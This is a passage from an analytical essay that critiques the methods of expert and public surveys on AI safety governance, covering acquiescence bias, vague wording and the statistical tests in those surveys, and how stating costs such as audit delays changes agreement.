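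The 2025 survey on thresholds makes it possible to put a limit on habitual agreement among AI experts. The statement that AI companies alone should choose the thresholds had a mean of -1.43. Suppose that habitual agreers chose "somewhat agree" (1) and that everyone else strongly disagreed (-2), which leaves the most room for acquiescence:

a × 1 + (1 − a) × (−2) = −1.43

a = 0.19

At most 19% of those respondents can have been agreeing regardless of a statement's content, and the real share was probably much lower because some people must have disagreed only mildly. Even if it was 19%, excluding those people would reduce 98% agreement only to 97.5%. But a hostile statement like this one is a weaker test of whether undecided people tend to agree, because most experts probably had a firm opinion on it.

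The 2023 survey has no reversed statements, so nobody can calculate *a* from its results. A new survey could randomly give each expert the original version of some statements and the reversed version of others, as Hill and Roberts did. With as many ratings as in 2023 (2,285), the average gap between the versions would have a margin of error of about 3 points, or somewhat more because ratings from the same expert are correlated. That would be precise enough to tell an average gap of 15 points from one of 5, but not to do the same for any single practice.

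The reversed statements would need careful wording. "Labs need not commission audits" is better than "Labs should not commission audits", because an expert who thinks audits should be optional would reject both the latter and the original statement. Saris and colleagues advise against relying on a balanced mix of positive and negative statements to correct for habitual agreement, because people answer negative statements less reliably and the mix only moves habitual agreers to the middle of the scale, which may not reflect their views either. Reversed statements seem more useful for measuring the habit in a sample than for correcting it.

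### Lab employees and academics

If some groups of experts acquiesce more than others, they should agree more with almost everything. At first sight the 2023 survey has such a group. Schuett and colleagues report an overall mean of 1.54 for the staff of AI labs, 1.36 for people from think tanks and nonprofits (civil society), and 1.16 for academics. But the differences on individual practices run in both directions:

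| Practice | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Register large training runs with a government | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Let other labs' researchers examine models | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Have a risk committee on the board | 1.61 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

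Lab staff were less supportive of pausing and of involving governments, and more supportive of practices that companies can run by themselves or among themselves. A habit of agreeing would not produce this pattern on its own, but it could still have contributed, and the pattern may be partly chance. With 25 people from labs and at most 13 in each of the other groups, only a very large difference on a single practice would have been statistically significant, and none was.

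The paper reports that the overall difference was significant, but the test behind that result is doubtful. Schuett and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares each member of one group with each member of the other, so U can't be larger than the number of pairs. Twenty-five lab employees and 13 academics form 325 pairs, but the paper reports a U of 325,295. The researchers must have compared individual ratings instead of people.

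This makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. One enthusiastic engineer's 50 ratings are not 50 independent opinions, and a few unusually keen or sceptical people could account for the whole difference. There also seems to be an error somewhere in the comparison between lab staff and civil society. The reported U is 1,106,715, which is more than the 812,500 pairs there would be if all 25 lab employees and all 13 people from civil society had rated all 50 statements.

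The difference between lab staff and academics may not exist. The paper's appendix gives each group's mean for every practice, and the average of these 50 means is about 1.42 for lab staff and 1.45 for academics, which doesn't match the reported 1.54 and 1.16. A proper test would calculate one average for each person and compare those averages between the groups. Outsiders can't run it, because Schuett and colleagues promised the respondents anonymity and kept the data on where they worked private.

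## Vague wording and the choice of statements

The statements themselves may explain more of the near-unanimity in 2023 than a habit of agreeing does. Many left important details open, and nearly all called for practices that a lab or a researcher had already recommended. Both probably raised agreement, although vague words like "appropriate" seem to have mattered less than what the statements would have required labs to do.

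### Statements that leave room for interpretation

Some of the statements include qualifiers that experts can interpret to suit their own views. Fifty of the 51 experts agreed that labs should put "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models after deployment. An expert who dislikes a particular restriction can call it inappropriate and still agree. An expert can also agree that labs should pause development if they find "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" while expecting no model to reach that point for decades. Another statement is that labs should not open-source powerful models (publish them for anyone to run and modify) "unless they can demonstrate that it is sufficiently safe to do so", which leaves unclear whom they would have to convince.

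Other statements leave the amount open. One is that "a significant fraction" of a lab's employees should work on safety rather than on making models more capable. Of 51 experts, 49 agreed, two were neutral and none disagreed. Suppose 20 of them had 10% of staff in mind, 20 had 25% and 11 had half. All 51 could accept "a significant fraction", but only 31 (61%) would accept "at least 20%", and only 11 (22%) would accept "at least 40%".

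The statements also give no starting date, even those about what a lab should do before training or deploying a model. Fifteen of them apply to "powerful" models, a word the survey's opening definitions did not cover.

But these gaps can't explain why some practices scored higher than others. The 15 statements about powerful models include both the most popular practice (risk assessment before deployment, 1.90) and the least popular (notifying other labs, 0.44). Escape clauses don't predict the scores well either. The eight statements that qualify the lab's duty with "appropriate", "adequate", "sufficiently dangerous", "unless" or "strongly consider" average 1.46, against 1.38 for the other 42.

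That comparison probably understates the effect of the qualifiers, because survey writers tend to add them where a blunter statement would meet objections. Schuett and colleagues thought that fewer experts would have agreed to releasing powerful models only through an API (which lets customers use a model without getting a copy) if the statement had said labs should do this, not just "strongly consider" it. A proper test would randomly assign experts to see the statement with or without the qualifier.

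### Definite duties

The five practices with the lowest scores all concern what a lab does before it releases a model. Four would require the lab to notify other labs (0.44), a government (0.90) or the people the model will harm (0.89), or to let researchers from other labs examine the model (0.72). The fifth, avoiding capabilities jumps (0.64), would stop a lab from deploying a model "much more capable than any existing models". This wording is also vague, since nobody has defined "much", but it makes no exception for a model that has passed every safety test.

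Some statements score high even though they impose a definite duty. Those on third-party audits (1.80) and outside red teams (1.76) have no escape clause and would require labs to commission both before deployment. But a lab can choose its own auditor and decide what to do with the findings, whereas it can't control how a rival uses advance notice of a release.

Experts strongly supported reporting accidents and near misses to "appropriate state actors and other AGI labs" (1.72), but were much less keen to notify the same recipients before a release. The choice of recipients therefore can't be the whole explanation, and experts seem to have objected more to giving notice before a release than to who would receive it. The statement on accidents also combines two questions, so an expert who wants labs to tell governments but not competitors can't answer it accurately. A new survey should name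 one recipient per statement.

It is also unclear what respondents meant when they disagreed. Schuett and colleagues suggested that some may have thought it unrealistic, rather than undesirable, for labs to notify one another. They suspected that labs already did so, since OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-4 and Claude on the same day, but acknowledged that the timing could be a coincidence.

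### Unfamiliar practices

A low score can also reflect unfamiliarity, as with enterprise risk management, where 25.5% answered "I don't know". Others may have chosen "neither agree nor disagree" for the same reason. One way to separate uncertainty from opposition is to leave out both answers and look only at those who took a side:

| Practice | Agreed | Disagreed | Took no side | Share in favour among those who took a side |
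| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security standards | 40 | 3 | 8 | 93% |
| Enterprise risk management | 29 | 3 | 19 | 91% |
| Notify affected parties | 20 | 2 | 14 | 91% |
| No unsafe open-sourcing | 43 | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| Inter-lab scrutiny | 23 | 6 | 10 | 79% |
| Avoid capabilities jumps | 21 | 6 | 10 | 78% |
| Notify other labs | 16 | 5 | 17 | 76% |

The statements in the first two rows are easy to compare because each recommends a type of standard, names two examples and adds that labs should tailor it to AGI. Security standards scored 1.48 and enterprise risk management 1.00, but support was almost the same among respondents who took a side. Naming a standard makes a statement more precise only for respondents who know the standard. Schuett and colleagues concluded that the examples in both statements were too specific, and that they should have described enterprise risk management more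 accessibly.

The statement about notifying affected parties has a different problem. The word "notify" is clear, but the statement doesn't say who the affected parties are. If a model may put translators out of work, for example, a lab might have to notify every translator or only a trade union. Of the 36 people who answered, 8 chose "I don't know", so vague wording can produce uncertainty as well as agreement.

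On open-sourcing, by contrast, only one expert took no side and seven disagreed, even though the statement made an exception for models that labs can show to be safe. The practice was familiar, and some experts evidently had a firm view on it.

### Where the statements came from

Vague wording explains only part of the agreement, because the list also favoured practices that people were likely to support. The statements came from the research literature, discussions with experts and colleagues, and labs' practices and plans. For example, OpenAI had announced that it would commission third-party model audits.

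Each source filters out unpopular ideas. Labs rarely adopt a safety practice that their own staff think is pointless, and researchers mostly publish proposals they believe in. The list contains nothing like "labs should release models early so that society can adapt", which some experts would support and others strongly oppose.

The results by sector allow a rough check on the circularity that one reviewer quoted by Reinstein and Pacchiardi suspected. According to the researchers, leading labs were already assessing risks before deployment, evaluating dangerous capabilities, using red teams and monitoring deployed systems, or were at least working on these practices. The average score for the four practices was 1.84 among lab employees, 1.84 among academics and 1.80 in civil society. If lab employees had mainly been endorsing their own employers' habits, they should have scored these practices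 higher than outsiders did. However, scores this close to the maximum could hide a small difference, and outsiders may also have taken their idea of good practice from the labs.

The three practices that no lab was publicly known to have (a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team) scored somewhat lower, averaging 1.35 among all respondents, against 1.82 for the four practices that labs already had. Even so, between 79% and 86% of respondents agreed with each of the three.

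Respondents suggested some more contentious ideas in the box for missing practices. One suggested caps on model size, and another wanted labs to report their computing clusters and training plans to one another. Two proposed merge-and-assist clauses, under which a lab promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead. If the main list had included more proposals of this kind, average agreement would probably have been lower than 85.2%, even with the same experts and scale.

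The same reviewer suggested using a rule to decide which statements to include. One such rule would include every practice that at least two published proposals recommend and at least one named expert opposes. This would deliberately favour controversial practices, so the average agreement would be a poor measure of consensus in the field as a whole, but the answers would better show where experts differ.

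### Testing the defence of abstract statements

Schuett and colleagues wrote that they deliberately kept the statements abstract because they had limited space and wanted to capture the general idea of each practice. Their defence of the high agreement as "a feature, not a bug" relies on others working out the details later.

This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to draw up an agenda. The question is how much of the support survives once somebody supplies the details, and three statements about risk assessment give an indication:

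| Statement | Strongly agree | Agreement share | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assess the risks of powerful models before deployment | 92% | 98% | 0% |
| Treat significant updates like new models, and repeat the assessment | 45% | 80% | 14% |
| Treat internal uses like external ones, and assess the risks first | 28% | 78% | 8% |

The second and third statements mostly specify when a lab should do the risk assessment that nearly everyone supported in the first. All 51 experts answered the first two. At least 24 of those who strongly agreed with the first did not strongly agree with the second, and at least six of the seven who opposed the second supported the first. The comparison is imperfect, because treating an update like a new model could involve more than a risk assessment, and only 36 people answered the third statement. Still, the answers suggest that experts who agreed with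 the first statement had quite different ideas of how often labs should assess risks.

The defence also fits awkwardly with other parts of the paper. Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement in general, but they also blamed it for some of the lower scores. They thought the statement about releasing models in stages (1.33) might have scored lower because it was too general, as the right approach depends on the circumstances. They speculated that experts were unsure about registering large training runs (1.06) because the statement did not specify which government body would keep the register.

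Both explanations could be right. A respondent may assume that a missing detail would be something sensible, or may worry about what somebody else would choose. An unnamed government body, for instance, could be a technical agency or an intelligence service. But the statement on reporting accidents didn't name the government body either, and it scored 1.72, so the missing name can't be the whole reason registration scored lower.

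The larger problem is that the paper describes the details of each practice as "still very much up for debate" but also suggests that people drafting regulations could use the findings to decide which specific provisions to include. The ratings support putting audits on the agenda, but they don't help with wording an audit requirement, which would have to settle the details that the statement left open.

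Diplomats use similarly vague wording to get agreement. In the Paris Call of November 2026, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic promised to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). But the signatories set no shared risk limits (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

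### What happened when statements competed

The 2025 survey on thresholds shows how the same five-point scale works with different statements. Schuett and colleagues ran it in September and October 2024 and published the results in August 2025. They invited 379 people, most of them from a network of AI experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and 166 took part. The 98 statements came under 13 questions, several of which had competing answers:

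| Question | Statement | Mean agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who should set thresholds? | Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| | Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| | Governments alone | -0.42 |
| | AI companies alone for now, governments later | -1.03 |
| | AI companies alone | -1.43 |
| How many tiers of risk thresholds? | More than two | 0.50 |
| | Two | 0.02 |
| | A single threshold | -0.67 |
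| What should risk thresholds be based on? | Expert opinion | 0.63 |
| | Thresholds in other industries | 0.61 |
| | Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| | Risks people accept in everyday life | -0.02 |

A risk threshold here is defined by how likely and how severe a harm is. Four of the twelve averages are clearly below zero, but none was negative in 2023, so the scale alone doesn't create a ceiling.

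The two surveys differed in subject and sample as well as wording, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the statements. Comparisons within the thresholds survey are more convincing because they involve largely the same people. Agreement in that survey was high when a statement named a general quality and lower when it described a way of achieving it. The experts agreed that thresholds should be "justified" (1.42), but none of the four ways of justifying a risk threshold scored above 0.63. They also agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainties (1.38), but agreed much less that thresholds should be expressed as numbers or ranges of numbers (0.62), with 32% neutral.

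Offering competing answers doesn't always reveal a preference, though. An expert can base a risk threshold on expert opinion, other industries and cost-benefit analysis at the same time, and these three options received almost equal support. The statements on who should set thresholds separated the options better because words like "solely" made some of them incompatible, but "solely" also makes a statement easy to reject. The most popular option was a panel that could include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected, and the statement left open who would have the final word. Some of its support may come from this vagueness, as with the support for "appropriate" restrictions.

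A negative average can also reflect agreement. The score of -1.43 for leaving thresholds to companies means that the experts broadly rejected the idea. The most divisive statement, by the researchers' measure, was that some thresholds should depend on the computing power used in training, with an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.97. In the 2023 survey, the statement about avoiding capabilities jumps had a higher standard deviation of 1.17 (the square root of its variance of 1.36). The experts in the later survey had more statements they could reject together, but they were not unusually divided.

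The choice of statements also limited this survey. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had not asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and that their questions may have implied that they were. Four participants complained that the fixed answers left little room to disagree with the survey's assumptions.

### Rewriting the statement on audits

A survey designer can make a statement more specific by adding an actor, a trigger, a timing, a scope and a consequence. The 2023 statement on audits was "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". A more specific version might be:

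*From 2028, no company should release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until a government-accredited auditor has tested it for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities and confirmed that the company has fixed any serious problems.*

| Detail | 2023 statement | Rewritten statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | A third party | A government-accredited auditor |
| Trigger | "Powerful models" | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
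| Timing | Before deployment, no starting date | Before release, from 2028 |
| Scope | Not stated | Biological and cyber capabilities |
| Consequence | None | No release until the company fixes serious problems |

Experts care who does the auditing. In the thresholds survey, the statement that accredited third parties should check whether AI systems exceed thresholds scored 1.28. When the statement said "unaccredited or accredited" auditors, the score fell to 0.46. But some supporters of audits may think accreditation would leave too few auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the state's new AI law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't yet exist.

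People can disagree about both the trigger's measure, computing power, and its number, 10²⁶ operations. The number comes from a US executive order that has since been rescinded, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Using computing power to decide which systems need further scrutiny scored 0.79 among experts outside the private sector and -0.17 among those in it. This gap may be less reliable than it looks because both groups seem to have been small. All the reported averages are exact multiples of 1/33 for experts outside the private sector and 1/12 for those in it, which suggests that the comparison included only 33 and 12 people, respectively.

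Respondents might disagree about whether an audit just before release comes too late. Experts favoured checking systems against thresholds before deployment (1.46) more than during (0.83) or before (0.46) training. Someone who worries about models a company uses internally might reject the rewritten statement because it applies only to releases. Others might prefer audits on a regular schedule, such as the annual ones required by the Illinois law described in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026).

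The Illinois audits also differ in scope, since they cover developers' safety practices. The 2023 experts supported audits of a lab's governance (1.34) less strongly than audits of its models (1.80). An expert who wants a stricter audit might also oppose the rewritten statement because it leaves out the risk of losing control of an AI system, and the survey would record that answer as opposition to audits.

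Experts would probably disagree most about what a company must do when a system exceeds a threshold. In the thresholds survey, they agreed that a company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold (average 1.49). They agreed less strongly that a company should pause development and deployment when it can't adequately reduce the dangers of a model that exceeds a capability threshold (0.83). On whether to avoid strict rules, such as a ban on deploying any system above a risk threshold, the average was 0.00.

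Putting all five details into one statement makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose that 90% of experts accept each detail and that their objections are unrelated. The share who accept all five is then

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

So 59% would support the rewritten statement even though each detail has 90% support. If the same tenth of experts objected to every detail, support would be 90%, and if each expert objected to at most one, it would be 50%. The total alone wouldn't show which detail had lowered it.

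It is therefore better to ask about the details one at a time. A survey could first ask whether labs should commission audits at all. If respondents say yes, it could then ask who should carry out the audits, which models they should cover and what should happen if an auditor finds a serious problem. Each question needs to briefly explain any technical terms. Otherwise, a figure like 10²⁶ operations could confuse respondents, as the names of the risk management frameworks did in 2023.

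## Stating a cost in the question

The rewritten statement on audits still doesn't mention that an audit takes time and that a company waiting for one may lose customers or fall behind a competitor. Respondents have to decide for themselves how large these drawbacks would be, and many probably assume they would be very small.

Someone who assumes a cost close to zero and reads "Should labs commission audits?" ends up answering the question "are audits good?"

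The invented figures from the earlier model show how stating a cost can change agreement. With a threshold of zero, agreement with the four practices ranged from 95% to 99%. If each practice had an extra cost of 5 units, agreement would fall to 0% for the incident response plan and 50% for the outside audit, but only to 93% for staged release and the pause.

When a question doesn't state the tradeoff, one expert may imagine a delay of a few days and another a delay of several months, so even if they give the same answer, they are judging different proposals.

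Polls of the public also get lopsided answers when they don't mention a tradeoff. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that about three quarters of Americans thought employers, companies and schools should disclose when they use AI to evaluate or make decisions about people, while fewer than 6% disagreed. When asked to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal. Opposition was much higher when the question gave a reason for it, but the two questions were about different policies, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of mentioning a tradeoff.

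There are several ways to add a price to the statement on audits:

| Method | Example |
| --- | --- |
| An "even if" clause | Labs should commission audits before deployment, even if this delays the release. |
| Arguments first | Respondents read a case for audits and a case against them, then say whether they favour the proposal. |
| A varied amount | Labs should commission audits before deployment, which would delay the release by [two weeks / three months / a year]. |

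The clause adds only a few words. Arguments can take several minutes to read, and varied amounts require enough respondents to divide into groups.

### Fathom's survey of the American public

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, used "even if" clauses in a survey in early 2026. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, the polling firm Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February. (Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action*, a report on its 2025 polling, also mentions 2,036 interviews, so it is worth checking the number before quoting it.)

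Fathom's *AI Governance* asked about tradeoffs because standard polls find easy agreement on abstract principles, which does little to help anyone make policy. Respondents first rated the importance of twenty principles for a good future with AI. The survey then attached costs to these principles, asking about accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies" and verification "even if it slows innovation". Finally, respondents chose between principles that might conflict.

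| Subject | Cost or alternative | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability | Liability risks for companies | 87% important |
| Verification | Slower innovation | 86% important |
| Slowing AGI until its risks are better understood | None stated | 83% support |
| International coordination on AGI | None stated | 47% support |
| International coordination on AGI | The US gives up some control | 34% support |
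| International coordination on AGI | The US keeps full control | 49% to 41% |
| Shared decisions about AI | Companies decide | 53% to 35% |
| Public AI infrastructure | Private companies | 50% to 37% |
| Work keeps its meaning and economic security | Market forces decide | 66% to 23% |
| Active support for workers | The market adapts | 59% to 32% |

Fathom reports that support for accountability and verification "barely moved" when the costs were added. The size of the change is hard to tell because the 87% and 86% come without the matching figures from the plain ratings. The only figure that could help is the 90% for child safety, the top priority, but accounts of it differ. Fathom says 90% called child safety "very important", while Axios says 90% called it important to verify that AI products for children are safe before use.

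The difference matters because the 87% and 86% are totals for everyone who called a principle important. Fathom (2024) calculated such totals in an earlier poll by adding "very important" and "somewhat important". If 90% is also a total, and the highest of the twenty, support for accountability fell by at most 3 points and support for verification by at most 4. If 90% is the share for "very important" alone, the plain totals could have been as high as 100%, and the drops could be as large as 13 and 14 points. The tables in Fathom's full report give the exact wording and base figures needed to quote the size of the drop.

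Even a tiny drop may not show that people would give up much for accountability. Liability falls on companies, and respondents who distrust AI companies may see that as a benefit. Respondents had also just rated the plain versions of the principles, and some may have repeated their answers to be consistent. Showing half the sample only the plain version and the other half only the version with a cost would avoid this problem.

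Support for international coordination fell 13 points, or by more than a quarter, when it meant that the United States would give up some control over its own AI decisions. This cost had more effect than company liability, probably because many Americans would feel it as their own. The drop from 83% to 47% is different because neither question stated a cost. It is the gap between support for slowing AGI and support for a particular way of slowing it.

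When Americans had to choose between coordination and national control, coordination won by 49% to 41%, so the 34% also doesn't mean that only a third of them prefer coordination. Some people may have rejected coordination at the stated cost in the first format but liked the alternative even less in the second. A cost clause measures whether people will accept a proposal, but it doesn't measure what they would accept instead.

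Child safety, the public's first priority, is perhaps the most striking case. According to the executive summary of Fathom's *AI Governance*, people were split between requiring companies to verify safety before launch and letting them launch faster with continued monitoring. Both options are ways of protecting children, so people who value child safety equally could still disagree about whether to delay a launch.

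Fathom concludes that agreement breaks down when American competitiveness is at risk. Another explanation is that any either/or question produces a closer result than a rating does. The questions about workers are evidence against this, because they used the same format and the margin was still wide, at 66% to 23%. The format probably matters too, but it can't explain why some choices were much closer than others.

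### When the stated cost is not a cost

A clause about slower AI development has a particular weakness, as a September 2026 poll illustrates. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Support appears to remain high even when the question states a serious drawback.

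But in the same poll, 30% wanted US companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. These 77% would welcome slower development, so the clause could only test the other 23%, for whom the delay might be a real drawback. Support for the standards in that smaller group could be anywhere from 39% to 100%, based on the published totals. If all of the 77% supported the standards, the remaining supporters would be 9% of the sample, which is 39% of the smaller group. Support there would reach 100% if all the opponents and undecided people came from the 77%. A table that broke down the answers on standards by the answers on pace would show the actual figure.

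Fathom's clause about innovation has the same problem, since 83% of its respondents supported slowing AGI. The problem applies to experts too. An expert who thinks AI is advancing too fast may support audits partly because they cause delays, and would then agree more readily if the delay were longer.

A survey can deal with this by first asking whether respondents want AI development to go faster or slower, then reporting the two groups separately. It can also choose a cost that supporters of safety would regret even if they want slower progress. For example, a question could say that the audits would take a tenth of a lab's safety researchers away from other work.

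The cost also has to be relevant to the decision. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a report on the Quinnipiac poll, says that 81% put safety before innovation and 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important. It adds that the poll left unclear how people rank safety against staying ahead. The phrase "even if it slows down AI development" leaves open whether China would slow down as well, and someone who supports the standards may be assuming that it would.

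The words "even if" may push respondents towards agreement, because they present the drawback as an objection that a supporter has already considered and dismissed. A Gallup poll balanced this by putting an "even if" clause in both options. 80% preferred safety rules even if development was slower, while 9% preferred faster development even if there were fewer rules. When a question has only one proposal, neutral wording such as "this would delay the release" has much the same balancing effect.

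### Arguments for and against

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents a short debate before asking for their opinion. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it surveyed 1,202 American adults from online panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The questionnaire begins with background on AI and then describes a proposal for AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. These programs would have to pass tests run by the government or an approved third party before general use.

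Respondents then read five arguments for the proposal and five against it, in alternating order, and rated how convincing each was. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the material to make sure it was balanced and used the strongest arguments, according to the Program for Public Consultation's summary of the results, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

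| Argument for pre-testing | Convincing | Argument against pre-testing | Convincing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | 83% | Caution slows development, raises prices and loses benefits | 60% |
| Companies cut corners to beat competitors | 84% | Industry can test faster than government | 64% |
| Errors have already done irreversible harm | 84% | Existing laws make companies liable | 62% |
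| Companies have used AI to harm customers | 82% | The market will punish harmful products | 59% |
| AI programs can be biased against some groups | 77% | Officials could build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

After all ten arguments, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. The first argument against it described several costs, and 60% of respondents found it convincing. Since only 20% opposed the proposal, at least two thirds of the people convinced by that argument must have supported pre-testing anyway. This is better evidence than an "even if" clause can give, because these respondents had said they took the costs seriously.

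The respondents may have been easy to convince, however. At least 43% found both the first argument for pre-testing and the first argument against it convincing. People can reasonably see merit on both sides, but some of this overlap may come from a habit of agreeing. The most convincing argument against pre-testing was about political bias in the tests and had little to do with delay or money. A survey designer who assumes that delay is the main objection could easily miss this.

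The survey also asked how acceptable the proposal was on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 labelled "just tolerable". Here 70% of respondents gave a score above 5, 15% chose 5 and 15% went lower. Since 79% were in favour, at least 9% supported a proposal they found no better than tolerable. A scale with a labelled midpoint can reveal these reluctant supporters, whom a yes-or-no question would group with enthusiastic ones.

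Two related proposals did about as well. Government audits of AI programs already in use had 78% support. Requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they trained their AI had 74% support after respondents read two arguments for and two against. The audit question had no arguments of its own, but respondents had just read ten about pre-testing, so it doesn't show how people would answer without reading any arguments.

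The survey had no such comparison. Every respondent read the arguments, so we can't tell whether reading them raised or lowered support for pre-testing, which was 79%. The 2024 survey found 81% support, which suggests that opinion was stable but doesn't show how the arguments affected it. To measure that effect, a survey would have to show the arguments to a random half of its respondents.

The Fathom and Maryland results suggest that mentioning a cost lowers support for some policies but leaves a majority in favour of others. Support for international coordination fell from less than half of the public to a third when the cost was mentioned. Nearly four fifths still supported pre-testing after a full set of objections. But the Maryland arguments gave no amounts either. Respondents were told that regulation would "cost money" and slow development, and one who accepted this could have been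 thinking of a week's delay or of several years.

Experts would probably gain less from such a debate than the public does, since they have already heard most of the arguments. They would learn more from a sentence stating the size of the cost.

### Hypothetical answers

People who agree to a stated amount in a survey may not accept it in practice. Economists who study what people would pay for goods such as clean air or wildlife have long dealt with hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real.

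*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 28 studies that used the same method to measure what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35. The average ratio was well above that because the gap was much larger in some studies.

Respondents in these studies were asked about their own money. An academic who accepts a three-month delay for audits gives up nothing, but a lab employee with shares in the company might. The bias could therefore be larger when others bear the cost, although the studies don't measure this. A survey of experts can compare respondents whose employers would face the delay with everyone else. In 2023, lab staff were less keen than other respondents on pausing the development of dangerous models, and a question with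 a stated cost might widen that gap.

Questions about public policy may be more reliable than questions about personal payments. Vossler, Kerkvliet and colleagues (2003), in *Externally Validating Contingent Valuation*, compared a survey in Corvallis, Oregon, with a real local vote on paying for open space. The survey matched the vote when the researchers counted undecided respondents as "no". This is encouraging, though the Corvallis voters knew they would share the bill. Expert surveys can easily count undecided respondents the same way, and the agreement shares from 2023 already do so by keeping "I don't know" answers in the total.

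Respondents may also ignore the amount. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to have put a price on the cause of saving birds, whatever the number. Similarly, an expert could approve of "audits with a delay" without thinking about how long the delay is.

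Researchers can check this by asking random groups of respondents about different amounts. If support were the same for a two-week delay as for a year-long one, that would strongly suggest that respondents had ignored the length of the delay, or that many of them welcomed it. This check isn't possible when an "even if" clause doesn't state an amount.

### How long a delay would experts accept?

Suppose a survey asks 120 experts about this statement:

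*AI companies should commission third-party audits before releasing powerful models, which would delay each release by [two weeks / three months / a year].*

The survey randomly assigns 40 experts to each version. Because chance decides who sees which delay, the groups should be similar in other respects, and differences in their answers can be attributed to the delay, apart from sampling error. The results here are invented:

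| Delay | Support | Share | Share on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | 36 of 40 | 90% | 90% |
| 13 weeks (three months) | 24 of 40 | 60% | 58% |
| 52 weeks (a year) | 10 of 40 | 25% | 26% |

Support falls to half somewhere between three months and a year. The simplest way to estimate the point is to draw a straight line between those two results. Support drops by 35 points over 39 weeks, and it has to drop by 10 points to get from 60% to 50%:

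13 + (10 / 35) × 39 ≈ 24 weeks

But a straight line is unlikely to be right, because an extra month probably matters more when it is added to two weeks than to eleven months. A curve that falls steeply at first and then levels off fits all three results better:

support = D / (D + d)

Here d is the delay in the question and D is the delay at which support is 50%. When d equals D, the formula gives D / 2D, or one half. A D of about 18 weeks best fits the three results. In other surveys, support might fall more or less sharply than this curve allows, and the formula would then need a second number for the steepness.

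The straight line and the curve differ by six weeks because the survey included no delays between three months and a year. A fourth group, asked about a six-month delay, would help decide between them. In general, the amounts should lie on both sides of the point where support is likely to reach half, and a short trial with a few experts can help find that point.

The estimate is also imprecise because the groups are small. The 95% interval for D runs from about 12 to 28 weeks. With 51 experts, as in the 2023 survey, each group would have only 17, and the same shares would give an interval of about 9 to 35 weeks. That would be enough to tell experts who would accept a few months from experts who would accept a few days, but not three months from six.

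A recent decision by Anthropic provides a realistic amount for comparison. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the company had delayed training a model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

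On the invented curve, 18 / (18 + 6), or 75%, of experts would support a six-week delay. If an "even if" question didn't specify the length of the delay, we couldn't tell whether respondents had in mind about two weeks, which 90% accept, or a year, which 25% accept.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that measure, two weeks is a small delay, three months could change which company is in front, and a year could use up the whole American lead. The comparison with audits is loose, since Anthropic delayed training rather than a release, and chose the delay itself. But the example shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay of this length for safety, so experts should be able to take the question seriously.

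The question should also specify who has to wait. An expert may reject a three-month delay for one company but accept it as a rule for all companies, and a survey that doesn't distinguish the two cases will mix the answers.

Researchers can use the half-way point to compare practices that had the same agreement share in 2023. Suppose support for red teaming fell to 50% at a delay of four weeks, and support for audits did so at 18 weeks. Nearly all experts might endorse both practices when no cost is mentioned, but at a delay of six weeks, audits would have 75% support and red teaming 40%. Researchers can ask the same respondents about several practices if they draw a new random delay for each one, so an expert might see two weeks for audits and a year for red teaming.

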